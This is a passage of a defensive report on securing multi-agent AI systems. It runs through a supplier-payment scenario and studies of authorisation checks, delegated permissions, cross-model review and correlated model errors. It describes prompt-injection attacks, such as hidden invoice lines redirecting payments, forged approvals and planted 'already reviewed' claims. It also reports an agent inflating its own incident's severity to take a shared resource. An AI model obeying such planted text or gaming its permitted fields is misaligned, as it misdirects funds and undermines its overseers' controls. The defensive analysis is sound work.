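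Testing should also include changes in the team of agents. In 42 of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues examined, the set of agents was fixed, and the other two allowed only limited additions under one administrator. These 44 evaluations therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a supplier's agent joins halfway through a task.

### Routes that stay open

A filter can stop attacks on the route it covers and still leave the system vulnerable through other routes. In Paul and Nandy's test, signing nearly eliminated attacks through messages but left attacks through tool results at 43%, while the filter around each agent did almost the reverse. Yang and colleagues explain that an attack can combine several steps, and blocking one of them is not enough if another path leads to the same harm.

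Suppose a filter in the payment system inspects every message to the controller, but the invoice reader also saves its notes in a shared folder. If the payment worker checks that folder when an account number is missing, the false account number can reach the worker without appearing in any message. An attacker could also split the claim between two invoices, one saying that the supplier has changed banks and the other giving the new account number. Neither invoice needs to contain an instruction, and each may look harmless to a filter that inspects them separately.

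Blocking the source also does not repair what the attack has changed. Yang and colleagues found that researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention or containment. If a records worker changes Brandt's account number on Monday and the filter detects the attack on Tuesday, the false number remains in the database until someone corrects it. Software like PropGuard can make the agents redo their reasoning with the correct number, but it cannot recall a transfer that the bank has completed.

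## Refusing the action when a bad message gets through

The last good opportunity to stop a false payment is just before the system makes it. An authorisation check at that point can refuse the payment even when every agent has approved it, and unlike a filter, it doesn't have to recognise an attack.

### Four roles and a check before the last step

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tests such a check on a system that handles a database of 1,000 email records. A supervisor passes each task to three other agents in a fixed order. The researcher, which has few privileges, retrieves and summarises documents. The validator reads the summary and approves or rejects the task. The executor has the tools that change the records and carries out the tasks the validator approves. Only the researcher and the validator use a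 language model. The supervisor is ordinary software, so the experiment doesn't test a controller that an attacker could deceive.

Before the executor acts, software makes two checks. The first is for a token, a signed approval valid for one task and one use. The second, which the researchers call a policy oracle, checks whether the rules allow this action on these records. It does not use the retrieved documents or the validator's assessment.

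The researchers attacked the validator in two ways. In one, they replaced it with a routine that forged approvals and held the key for signing tokens, which represents an attacker in full control of the validator. In the other, the researcher agent retrieved a document falsely stating that someone had already reviewed and approved the task, and the real validator read a summary of that document. In each condition, the researchers ran 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, three times each, for a total of 180 trials.

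### Compromise without harm

Safin and colleagues report two rates for the unsafe tasks. The unsafe action rate is the share that the executor carried out. The Judgment Bypass Rate is the share in which the attack got past the validator's review, whether or not any harm followed:

Judgment Bypass Rate = unsafe tasks under attack in which the review was bypassed ÷ all unsafe tasks under attack

If a validator wrongly approves 6 of 24 unsafe tasks and the rule check stops all six, the Judgment Bypass Rate is 25% and the unsafe action rate is zero. A company that tracked only the unsafe action rate would not know that its validator approves a quarter of unsafe tasks, and might find out only when a mistake in the rules let one through.

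| Attack | Software checks | Judgment Bypass Rate | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker controls the validator | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Attacker controls the validator | On | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| False approval in a document | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| False approval in a document | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |
| False approval, with an observer | On | 4.2% | 0% | 7.4% |

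The first two rates come from 72 trials with unsafe tasks and the last from 108 trials with safe ones. When the attacker controlled the validator, the software checks reduced the number of unsafe tasks carried out from 72 to none. The Judgment Bypass Rate in those rows is 100% by design, because the researchers had removed the real review.

In the main runs, the executor carried out no unsafe tasks, but the rule check used the same safe and unsafe labels that the researchers used for scoring, so it could hardly have let one through. The researchers repeated the test with a handwritten list of permitted actions that did not use the labels, and the executor again carried out no unsafe tasks. However, the same group had written both the list and the tasks. The experiment is good evidence that a correct rule still works when the validator has failed, but it can't show how often a company will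 write correct rules.

### Removing one check at a time

The researchers also ran the 60 tasks once under each combination of the two checks, against an attacker with the signing key. The token alone gave the same result as no protection, and the rule check alone gave the same result as both checks together.

The token failed because the attacker could sign a valid one. Tokens should still help against an attacker without the signing key, who could not forge an approval or reuse an old one. Safin and colleagues did not test this. A company that uses tokens should keep the key out of its agents' reach.

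### An observer that reduces false alarms

The false approval in a document never caused the validator to approve an unsafe task, but it did cause it to reject about half of the safe ones. An attacker could use this to stop work, as with the hospital's blocked reminders. The software checks don't help, because they can only refuse tasks that the validator has approved. The difference between 59.3% and 49.1% therefore reflects variation in the validator's decisions.

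Adding an observer between the researcher and the validator reduced these false alarms from 49% to 7%, or from 53 to 8 of the 108 safe trials. The observer is another call to the same language model. It removes any claim in the summary that someone has already approved the task and leaves the rest unchanged.

However, the validator now approved three of the 72 unsafe trials. It had probably been rejecting almost anything that came with a suspicious claim, and without the claim it had to judge the tasks themselves. The rule check stopped all three. Without that check, the observer would have unblocked 45 safe tasks but allowed three unsafe actions, which would be a bad trade if those actions were large payments.

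The exact rates are unlikely to carry over to other systems. The false alarm rate without the observer varied so much between runs that its 95% interval runs from 28% to 70%. The false approvals were easy to spot, and in a separate test the observer sorted all 120 clean and altered cases correctly. Subtler claims would probably get past it more often.

### Narrower permissions at each delegation

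In their August 2026 report, Reid and colleagues propose two optional controls against confused deputies, to be weighed against a system's risks. The first narrows permissions at each delegation, so that a worker receives only what its sub-task needs and never more than the delegating agent holds.

When agents pass work to one another, the link between an action and the user's original request tends to be lost unless the system preserves it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a controller that summarises a user's task and gives part of it to a worker. The worker then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the system but not the user. The credential is valid, but nothing connects the action to what the user authorised.

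For *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) built software that issues a new token whenever one agent delegates to another. The new token can add restrictions but never remove them, works only for the receiving agent, and soon expires. Revoking a token also disables every token derived from it. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised worker could perform an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when agents passed on the original credential.

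That result follows almost directly from the design, because the worker can do only what its token lists. It is more useful for a company to know that a check took about 2.6 microseconds and that three common frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) do not narrow permissions this way by default. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells software of this kind, but a company can easily verify the defaults in its own system.

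The Australian Signals Directorate's May 2026 guidance, written with CISA (the American cybersecurity agency) and other allies, describes a hypothetical attack that exploits broad permissions. A company gives a procurement agent wide access to finances, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and inherits the agent's privileges. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action.

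The agencies recommend that agents be unable to change their own privileges, and that any delegation without prior approval have an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. They also recommend issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when an agent needs them, and removing extra rights as soon as a sub-task ends. The guidance contains no measurements of how well any of this works.

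### A fresh check at every privileged action

The second control from Reid and colleagues is to check authorisation again at each privileged action, especially after a handoff, a delay or a retry. They give the example of a procurement agent that may spend up to $20,000. During several days of negotiation, its owner corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The seller may already have shipped the goods by the time anyone notices.

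The CISA guidance calls for the same thing, with one central service that decides on each request. It warns that an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision if the system checks permissions only at startup.

### A payment the controller approved

In the supplier-payment system, the two controls would work together. Suppose a finance employee asks the system to pay the week's invoices. The request carries permission to read invoices and supplier records and to prepare payments to accounts already on record, but not to change a record. For a 4,800-euro invoice from Brandt, the controller allows a records worker to read Brandt's record and the payment worker to prepare one payment before the end of the day.

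As in the earlier attack, a hidden line in the invoice leads the controller to assign the records worker to change Brandt's bank account. The database refuses, because the worker may only read the record and the controller can't pass on a permission it never received. The controller then approves a payment straight to the new account, and the payment worker submits it. Before preparing the transfer, the banking software asks four questions:

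| Question | Where the software looks | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| May this worker prepare payments now? | Current permissions | Yes |
| Does the permission cover this invoice? | The worker's token | Yes |
| Is the amount within the order? | Purchase order | Yes |
| Is this Brandt's account? | Supplier database | No |

The software refuses the payment and sends it to the finance department. It doesn't use the controller's approval as an input, so a more persuasive hidden line would not have changed the result.

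The middle column matters as much as the questions, because each check needs a source that the agents under suspicion can't change. If the software took the permitted amount from the invoice reader's report, the misread comma would raise the limit to 480,000 euros and the payment would pass. If a records worker could edit the supplier database, the software might compare the attacker's account number with itself.

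Fairly simple rules can stop many attacks. In *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026) tested two such rules on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in agents' tasks. One required each destination, such as a bank account, to appear in the user's request or the organisation's directory. The other required the user to have asked for any high-risk change. Together they blocked 88.9% of the attackers' goals that involved changing or sending something, and left 91 of 97 legitimate tasks unaffected. The test replayed prepared tool calls, so it did not measure what a live agent would try after a refusal.

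### Permitted actions that are still wrong

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, ran live agents on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Their software allowed transfers only to recipients whom the user had named or already paid. Without this restriction, 46.5% of 288 attacks succeeded. When it was in place, the agent still tried to carry out the attacker's request in 122 of the attacks, but none succeeded.

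In eight other cases, the agent followed the hidden instruction but sent the money to someone the user had paid before, and the rules allowed it. With a second model, this happened in 11 of 140 cases and cost $41,250. Most of that was four payments of $10,000, in a task where the user had only asked a question. For the manufacturer, the equivalent would be paying a genuine supplier money it didn't owe. Matching each payment to an unpaid invoice and an order should prevent most of these payments, but Yu and colleagues did not test a rule that ties payments to specific requests.

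An agent can also cause harm through changes it is allowed to make to its own work. In *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026), two agents each handled a security incident and competed for a shared slot for urgent help. A software check stopped each agent from altering the other's incident, but it could not stop an agent from exaggerating the severity of its own incident to take the slot, because each agent was allowed to set that value.

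### Permissions that are too broad

A check enforces whatever permissions the company has granted, including mistaken ones. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) points out that every enforcement study it reviewed assumed a correct policy. None examined what happens when someone grants too many permissions because writing a narrower rule takes longer. That is probably a common way for these controls to fail, but there is little evidence about how often it happens.

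Kanchi doubts that companies can narrow permissions to each task, since they grant permissions by role and change them slowly, while assignments can change every hour. This seems too pessimistic for work like paying invoices, where software can read the supplier, amount and order from existing records. Kanchi's own check relied on a similar record of which agent owned each incident. The objection is stronger for open-ended work, such as finding the cause of an outage, where nobody knows in advance which systems the agent will need.

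A language model could write the permissions for each task, but it may lack the necessary information. Yu and colleagues tested Progent, a system that works this way, and 5.6% of attacks still succeeded. Most of the successful attacks involved two requests to pay a bill. Neither request named the recipient's account, so the model had no basis for restricting which account could be paid.

### Legitimate work that the rules did not foresee

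Strict rules can also block legitimate work. The software that Yu and colleagues built rejected a genuine bill because the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill. It could not distinguish this from an attack, because in both cases the account number came from a document, not the user. When there was no attack, the agent completed 34 of 48 runs with the software and 38 without it. Only two of the software's refusals in those runs blocked a legitimate payment, so much of the difference may be due to chance.

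The manufacturer would have the same problem whenever a supplier really changed banks. An employee needs a way to confirm the new account, preferably by calling a number already on file, and then update the record. Otherwise staff may switch the check off, as they may with a filter that raises too many false alarms. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) reports this problem in field tests of overly narrow policies.

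Reid and colleagues observe that tight limits also restrict companies to narrower, more procedural uses of agents, which is a reasonable tradeoff for payments. The CISA guidance is stricter and advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which appears to rule out unsupervised payments to suppliers. The agencies want the system's designers or operators to decide in advance which actions need human approval, so an agent can't classify its own payment as routine.

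## A second company's model as reviewer at Microsoft and GitHub

In 2026 Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub introduced products in which one company's model checks research reports or programs produced by another company's model. Authorisation checks can refuse a payment to an unknown account, but they don't detect a wrong conclusion in a report or a subtle bug in a program, because neither breaks an access rule.

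### How the reviewers work

Researcher is an agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot that writes reports from the web and a company's own documents. In its Critique mode, GPT writes the report and Claude reviews it before the user receives it. According to Microsoft, this review strengthens the report's structure and completeness, favours reputable sources and makes sure that key statements have clear citations. Microsoft's help page mentions no step in which GPT can answer an objection or the user can rule on one.

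Researcher's other new mode, Council, has GPT and Claude research the same question at the same time instead of having one review the other's work. Council keeps both full reports and adds a summary of where they agree, where they differ and what each contributes. The user then chooses one report or combines them.

GitHub's product is Rubber Duck, a reviewer in the command-line version of its coding assistant, Copilot. GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* explains that the reviewer can read the whole codebase but cannot edit files. It sorts its objections into blocking issues, non-blocking issues and suggestions. The main agent decides what to do about them, and can proceed despite a blocking issue. The user normally sees only the main agent's summary of the critique.

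| | Critique | Council | Rubber Duck |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | GPT | GPT and Claude, separately | Claude or GPT |
| Reviewer | Claude | None | A model from the other company |
| When it runs | On every report in this mode | On every question in this mode | When the main agent or the user asks |
| Who decides | The reviewing pass shapes the final report | The user | The main agent |

GitHub instructs Copilot to consult Rubber Duck after planning a substantial change, during complex work, after writing tests, and when it keeps failing. Copilot usually skips the review for small, well-understood changes. This saves time, but the main agent decides both when to request a review and whether to accept any objections. If it mistakes a risky change for a routine one, it may not request a review, although the user still can.

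### The reported gains and their baselines

Microsoft's evidence for Critique comes from gauravanand's *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (2026). Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points (13.88%) higher than Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6, which implies scores of about 57 and 50. The test was *DRACO* (2026), which grades open-ended research reports on 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity's product. Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, warns that each score reflects the whole system and the model that grades it.

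Microsoft took every score except its own from the DRACO paper. The 7.0-point difference is therefore between two companies' products, which also differ in search tools and instructions. To measure the effect of the review, Microsoft would have to compare Researcher with and without Critique. A third version, in which GPT reviewed its own draft, would show how much of the effect came from using Claude.

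GitHub's comparison is closer to what a customer needs. GitHub tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with and without GPT-5.4 as reviewer on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult problems from real software projects. The review closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. GitHub did not give the size of this gap, so the improvement could be large or small. With the review, Sonnet scored 3.8% higher on problems that involved at least three files and would normally take more than 70 steps, and 4.8% higher on the hardest problems.

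In one project, Rubber Duck found that a new scheduler would start and immediately exit without running any jobs. It also found a loop that overwrote the same entry on every pass, which silently removed three of four categories from every search.

However, GitHub did not report results for GPT-5.4 alone or for Sonnet with a fresh copy of itself as reviewer. Opus alone still did better than the pair, so a company should compare the price of the review with the price of using the stronger model.

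### A different model or an extra pass?

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the missing comparisons for a newer pair of models. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 competition problems, then reviewed both sets of drafts. The reviewer had to return a complete program and could not run any code. The table shows the share of programs that passed hidden tests and the average price and time per problem.

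| Who wrote the draft | No review | Claude reviews | GPT reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6%, $0.19, 39 s | 89.7%, $0.44, 112 s | 84.5%, $0.31, 68 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4%, $0.23, 86 s | 91.4%, $0.39, 136 s | 82.8%, $0.38, 118 s |

Claude's review raised the accuracy of GPT's drafts by 18.1 percentage points, while GPT's review of its own drafts raised it by 12.9. GPT therefore achieved about 70% of the gain without a different model. The remaining difference was six problems, and even that may have little to do with using a different model, because Claude is also the stronger programmer here. Claude working alone was more accurate than any pair that included GPT, and cost about half as much as having Claude review GPT's drafts.

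In the reverse order, GPT fixed three of Claude's failing programs but broke 13 working ones, often apparently by rewriting a sound solution. Rubber Duck limits this risk because its reviewer only comments. Critique lets the reviewer change the result, but it uses the order that worked in this experiment, with GPT drafting and Claude reviewing.

A different model looks more useful for finding errors than for rewriting answers. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. One review by a fresh Claude session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh Claude sessions found 42.7%. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so GPT may have been the better reviewer. The scoring may also have favoured GPT, because software matched the reviewers'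 comments against descriptions in Korean, and 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the first round were in English.

The broadest support for using a different model as reviewer comes from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), which covered 37 models. It measured how much more accurate a model's answers were after a reviewer model removed those it judged wrong. Accuracy rose more when the reviewer came from another family than when it was the same model or a relative, and strong models were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family. Part of the advantage of using another family may come from strong models checking weaker ones, whose answers leave more room for improvement.

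Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, tested 48 pairs of open-weight models, with each model reviewing the other, and compared the reviewed answers with what the stronger model in each pair achieved alone. Review cost 2.6 to 2.8 times as much and beat the stronger model in only 9 of the 96 cases, mainly because reviewers tended to follow the draft. When the stronger model could solve a question alone but read a wrong draft first, its final answer was right only 40% of the time.

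The same two models were more useful when neither read the other's answer. Zhang and Shrestha trained a small classifier to choose between two independent answers, using figures such as their length and the models' confidence. This method was cheaper and 4.2 points more accurate than having the stronger model review the weaker one's answer, but only 1.2 points more accurate than the stronger model alone. The models had at most 72 billion parameters and mostly ran without extended reasoning, so current commercial models may follow a bad draft less often.

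These experiments suggest that much of the gain from a second company's model comes from the extra pass or from the reviewer being stronger. A company should test for both effects before it pays for a second supplier. It should also test candidates as reviewers, since their scores on ordinary questions can be a poor guide to how well they review. In *Who Should Verify?*, Bui and Mai (2026) compared two models that had each answered 803 of 1,000 questions correctly alone. When the two reviewed a third model's answers, 786 of which were correct, GPT-5.4-mini raised the number of correct answers to 813 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lowered it to 762. They corrected similar numbers of errors, but Haiku changed 122 correct answers to wrong ones, compared with 66 for GPT-5.4-mini.

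### Nine models checking one another

Using more models can raise accuracy further, but it costs more. *Beyond Self-Checking*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, describes Sup, a system in which nine models check one another's answers. Software scores the models' confidence from the probabilities they assign to their own words. Sup then combines the sound parts of several responses into one answer. The paper reports that Sup scored 52.15% on 1,369 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects, 7.41 points above the best single model.

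Most of this gain came from choosing one of the models' answers by confidence, which alone scored 49.23%. The rest of Sup's method added 2.92 points, or about 40 questions. The full method correctly answered only three questions that every model had failed. Neither comparison shows what the best model would have scored with nine attempts of its own.

Stronger single models have come out since the experiment, so 52.15% is a poor guide to what the best systems can now do on the exam. The margins over one model and over simple selection are more useful, but they may shrink as individual models improve. The manufacturer would struggle to justify nine readings of every invoice when two readings and a database look-up can catch most of the same mistakes.

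### Four rules for a critical task

A company that uses a second model has to decide what happens when the two models disagree. It can limit the reviewer to giving advice, as in Rubber Duck, or give it a veto. It can also require both models to reach the same answer independently before the system acts, or send disagreements to a person. Council is close to this last option, although its user receives both reports even when they agree.

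Suppose the manufacturer makes 1,000 payments a month and 20 of them would be wrong without a second model. The following figures are assumptions, chosen to show how the rules differ:

- A reviewer that reads the first model's draft objects to 12 of the 20 wrong payments and to 49 of the 980 good ones.
- When the reviewer only advises, the first model accepts nine of the 12 sound objections and five of the 49 unfounded ones. Each unfounded one turns a good payment into a wrong one.
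- When both models read the invoice independently, they make the same mistake on four payments. They disagree on the other 16 wrong payments and on 40 good ones.
- Staff who receive the disagreements spend five minutes on each and let one wrong payment through.
- One pass by a model costs €0.10 and takes 30 seconds, and staff time costs €40 an hour.

| Rule | Wrong payments made | Good payments delayed | Monthly price | Waiting time |
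|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second model | 20 | 0 | €100 | 30 seconds |
| Reviewer advises | 16 | 0 | €206 | 1 minute, or 1.5 after an objection |
| Reviewer can veto | 8 | 49 | €200 | 1 minute, but vetoed payments stay blocked |
| Both must agree | 4 | 40 | €200 | 30 seconds, but mismatches stay blocked |
| Disagreement goes to a person | 5 | 40 | €387 | 30 seconds, or hours for 56 payments |

Advice blocks no payments but prevents few errors, because the model that made the mistake also judges the objection. A veto prevents more errors, but someone still has to deal with the blocked payments. Sending disagreements to a person costs about €187 more than leaving them blocked and allows one more wrong payment, but the 40 good suppliers get paid. That is probably the best of these rules for the manufacturer, since one misread comma could cost it €475,200.

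The independent reading is also better suited to catching that mistake. A reviewer given "480,000" beside "supplier verified" may accept both. A second model given only the invoice would probably read 4.800,00 euros correctly, and software can detect that the two amounts differ.

Requiring agreement works for payments because an amount or account number has one correct form. Two good research reports will never match word for word, so a company would first have to decide which conclusions must match. The result for payments also depends heavily on the assumption that the two models share only four mistakes. If they shared 15 of the 20, requiring agreement would do worse than the veto in the table. The models might well agree on an attacker's account number on the invoice, because both would read it correctly.

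Sedoc, Zhang and Foster measured the downside of a strict veto in *Trust but Verify* (2026). One model defended its answers to graduate-level science questions while a second model questioned it and then accepted or rejected each answer. The system treated an answer as reliable only if the second model accepted it and the first had not changed it. The table converts their percentages into approximate numbers per 100 questions.

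| First model and verifier | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Right, held back | Wrong, held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 42 | 1 | 36 | 21 |

The GPT pair let through almost no wrong answers but held back nearly half of the right ones. This could be acceptable for a few very large payments, but checking every invoice this way would overwhelm a finance department. The models in each pair came from the same company, so the result is better evidence for using a separate reviewer than for using a second supplier. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, some weaker pairs accepted answers that were no more accurate than those they rejected, or even less accurate, so a veto is useful only if the reviewer is good enough at the task.

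### A second opinion is not verification

The objection to all four rules is that a second model only adds another opinion. If a research report cites a study that does not exist, the reviewer may approve the citation because it looks plausible. It may also misread a real source, or accept a false claim because it appears on a reputable-looking website. Critique's requirement that key statements have clear citations does not prevent these errors, because a clear citation can still be false.

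The objection is correct, and agreement between models can be very misleading. Bui and Mai used two procedures to check a numerical claim in each of 48 forecast reports on Singapore's electricity demand. The procedures disagreed on only five reports. Recomputing the figures from the source data showed that each procedure was right on just eight of the 48, so at least 35 of the 43 answers on which they agreed were wrong. A company that sent only the disagreements to a person would have missed nearly all of the errors.

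A calculation settled the question in that case, and companies can often use similar checks that don't depend on either model's judgment. Software can check whether a cited document exists and whether a quoted sentence appears in it. It can add up an invoice, compare the total with the order and look up the supplier's account. It can also run tests on programs.

The programming experiment suggests how much tests could add. Claude's drafts passed on 106 of 116 problems, and GPT's review fixed three of the failures but broke 13 programs that had worked. If the system had run the hidden tests on both versions and kept whichever passed, it would have solved 109. It would also have solved 109 with Claude reviewing either its own drafts or GPT's, so with perfect tests the choice of reviewer would hardly have mattered. Real tests are less complete than the hidden ones, so 109 is an upper limit.

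Look-ups could also remove some false alarms. In Song's experiment, about 9% of the false alarms from GPT and Gemini reviewers seemed to come from gaps in the reviewers' knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a tool or feature did not exist. Searching the current documentation would settle such an objection faster than a debate between two models.

Each of these checks is narrow, however. Software can confirm that a quotation is in a source but not that the source is right, and tests can detect only the faults that somebody thought to test for. Models are useful for questions that need judgement, such as whether a passage supports a broad claim or whether a purchase makes sense for its stated project. GitHub sensibly combines tests with model review when Rubber Duck reviews new tests before Copilot runs them, because a program can pass a badly written test and still be wrong.

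The manufacturer should therefore run the software checks first. If they stopped 15 of its 20 wrong payments, the second model could stop at most five more, though it would still delay about 40 good ones. It might then make sense to use the second model only for large payments or new suppliers.

### Data, upkeep and people

A second supplier also receives the company's data. Microsoft treats Anthropic as a subprocessor, a company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf. An administrator has to allow Anthropic's models before anyone can use Critique. After that, Researcher uses Critique by default, according to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, so confidential material may reach Claude even though the user never chose a second model. For the manufacturer, this data would include suppliers' prices and bank details, so it should send the second model only the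 fields that model needs.

A company also has to retest the pairing whenever either model changes, because an upgrade can change which errors the reviewer catches and how many good results it makes worse. In May 2026, for example, GitHub replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 as a reviewer for Claude and added a Claude reviewer for GPT (GitHub, 2026). GitHub uses Rubber Duck only when a suitable second model is available. That is reasonable for a coding assistant, but a payment system should hold a critical task if the required reviewer is unavailable.

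Human review is the hardest part to expand. Staff at the manufacturer would have to settle 56 disagreements each month, or two or three per working day. With ten times as many payments and the same error rates, they would have to settle 560, which would take about 47 hours. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight of agents can become overloaded faster than people can intervene. Reviewers also catch less when they are tired, as Anthropic found in its test of approval prompts.

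Council has a milder form of the problem, since a careful user now has two full reports to read instead of one. In *Dual‑Model Researcher*, an independent analysis from April, Berry (2026) concluded that Researcher's output still needed human review and that the product lacked controls and reporting for large companies.

The reviewers' own severity labels only partly separate correct findings from false alarms. In Song's experiment, the models from other companies marked 70% of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 55% of their false alarms. A better way to save people's time is to let software settle whatever it can, such as a disagreement over an amount stated in the purchase order. For the remaining cases, staff should see the original invoice and both answers before either model's argument, because people may be as inclined as models to follow the first answer they read.

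## Whether two models fail on the same cases

The manufacturer's gain from a second model depended on the assumption that both models would make the same mistake on only four of the 20 wrong payments. Engineers faced a similar uncertainty long before language models, when they began running several versions of a program to guard against faults in any one version.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

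In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and the system runs every version and takes the majority answer. People calculating the benefit usually assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from one specification, which the researchers had rewritten after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million tests and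 compared every output with that of a trusted reference program.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as many. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of those too.

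Some of the students made the same mistake. Four, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers store numbers with limited precision. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the Virginia and Irvine students had programmed casually, that the testing was inadequate and that the task was too small to allow much diversity. They also cited their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which identical faults were rare.

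Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the Los Angeles group had counted identical faults rather than joint failures, and had published no test of independence. Faults that look unrelated in the code can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics tested 20 other programs and also rejected independence. Better development methods might reduce joint failures, but the critics had no measurements to support this.

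Knight and Leveson found that voting greatly reduced failures. An average program in their experiment failed on 0.07% of the tests, while an average group of three, voting by majority, failed on 0.004%. If the programs had failed independently, the group's rate would have been about 0.0001%.

### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the missile specification to AI agents. They used 23 models, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

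The main cause was again a mistake in geometry. The specification required the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. This fault appeared in all three languages and in programs written by several companies' models.

Voting helped here too, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, most of this improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average single program would have failed about 173 times. Voting did not correct the mistake about circles whenever two of the three programs had made it.

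A few of the other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification. If the manufacturer's instructions don't state whether "amount" includes tax, two models from different companies may well make the same wrong guess. A company can reduce this kind of dependence by clarifying the instructions, without changing its models.

### What correlation costs

Suppose two checkers each miss a share *p* of the errors they examine. For each error, write 1 if a checker misses it and 0 if not. These numbers have an average of *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The covariance between the two checkers is the share of errors that both miss minus *p*², the share that both would miss if they were independent. The correlation of their misses, φ (phi), is the covariance divided by the variance:

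φ = (joint miss rate − *p*²) ÷ *p*(1 − *p*)

Rearranging this gives:

joint miss rate = *p*² + φ*p*(1 − *p*)

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent (φ = 0), 1% of errors get past both. If φ is 0.5, the share is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%.

| φ | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
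| 0.3 | 3.7% | 0.31% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

Correlation distorts the calculation most when the checkers are good. With φ at 0.3, the joint miss rate is about four times the independent figure for checkers that miss 10%, and about 31 times for checkers that miss 1%. The second checker misses a share *p* + φ(1 − *p*) of the errors that got past the first, which is the joint rate divided by *p*. As *p* becomes very small, this share approaches φ, so with a φ of 0.3, the second of two excellent checkers would miss about 30% of the errors the first let through.

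Two checkers rarely have the same miss rate. If the rates are *p* and *q*, the joint miss rate is *pq* + φ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of whether language models make the same errors. This group, which is not the one at Google and MIT, took answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

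| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The chance figures differ because Helm's questions have three wrong options each, while most of Hugging Face's have nine. After adjusting for chance, the two results are fairly similar. Agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect on Helm, and 34% on Hugging Face.

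The 60% figure is the share of jointly missed questions on which two models give the same wrong answer, not the share of all their errors. If two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong and both miss eight of the same ones, 60% agreement on those eight means they share about five errors, or a quarter of each model's total. The agreement rate doesn't depend on how often both models are wrong, so it can't replace φ. The rate matters most when two models answer separately and software compares the results, because only identical wrong answers pass that check. If the second model only approves or rejects the first one's work, every joint failure matters.

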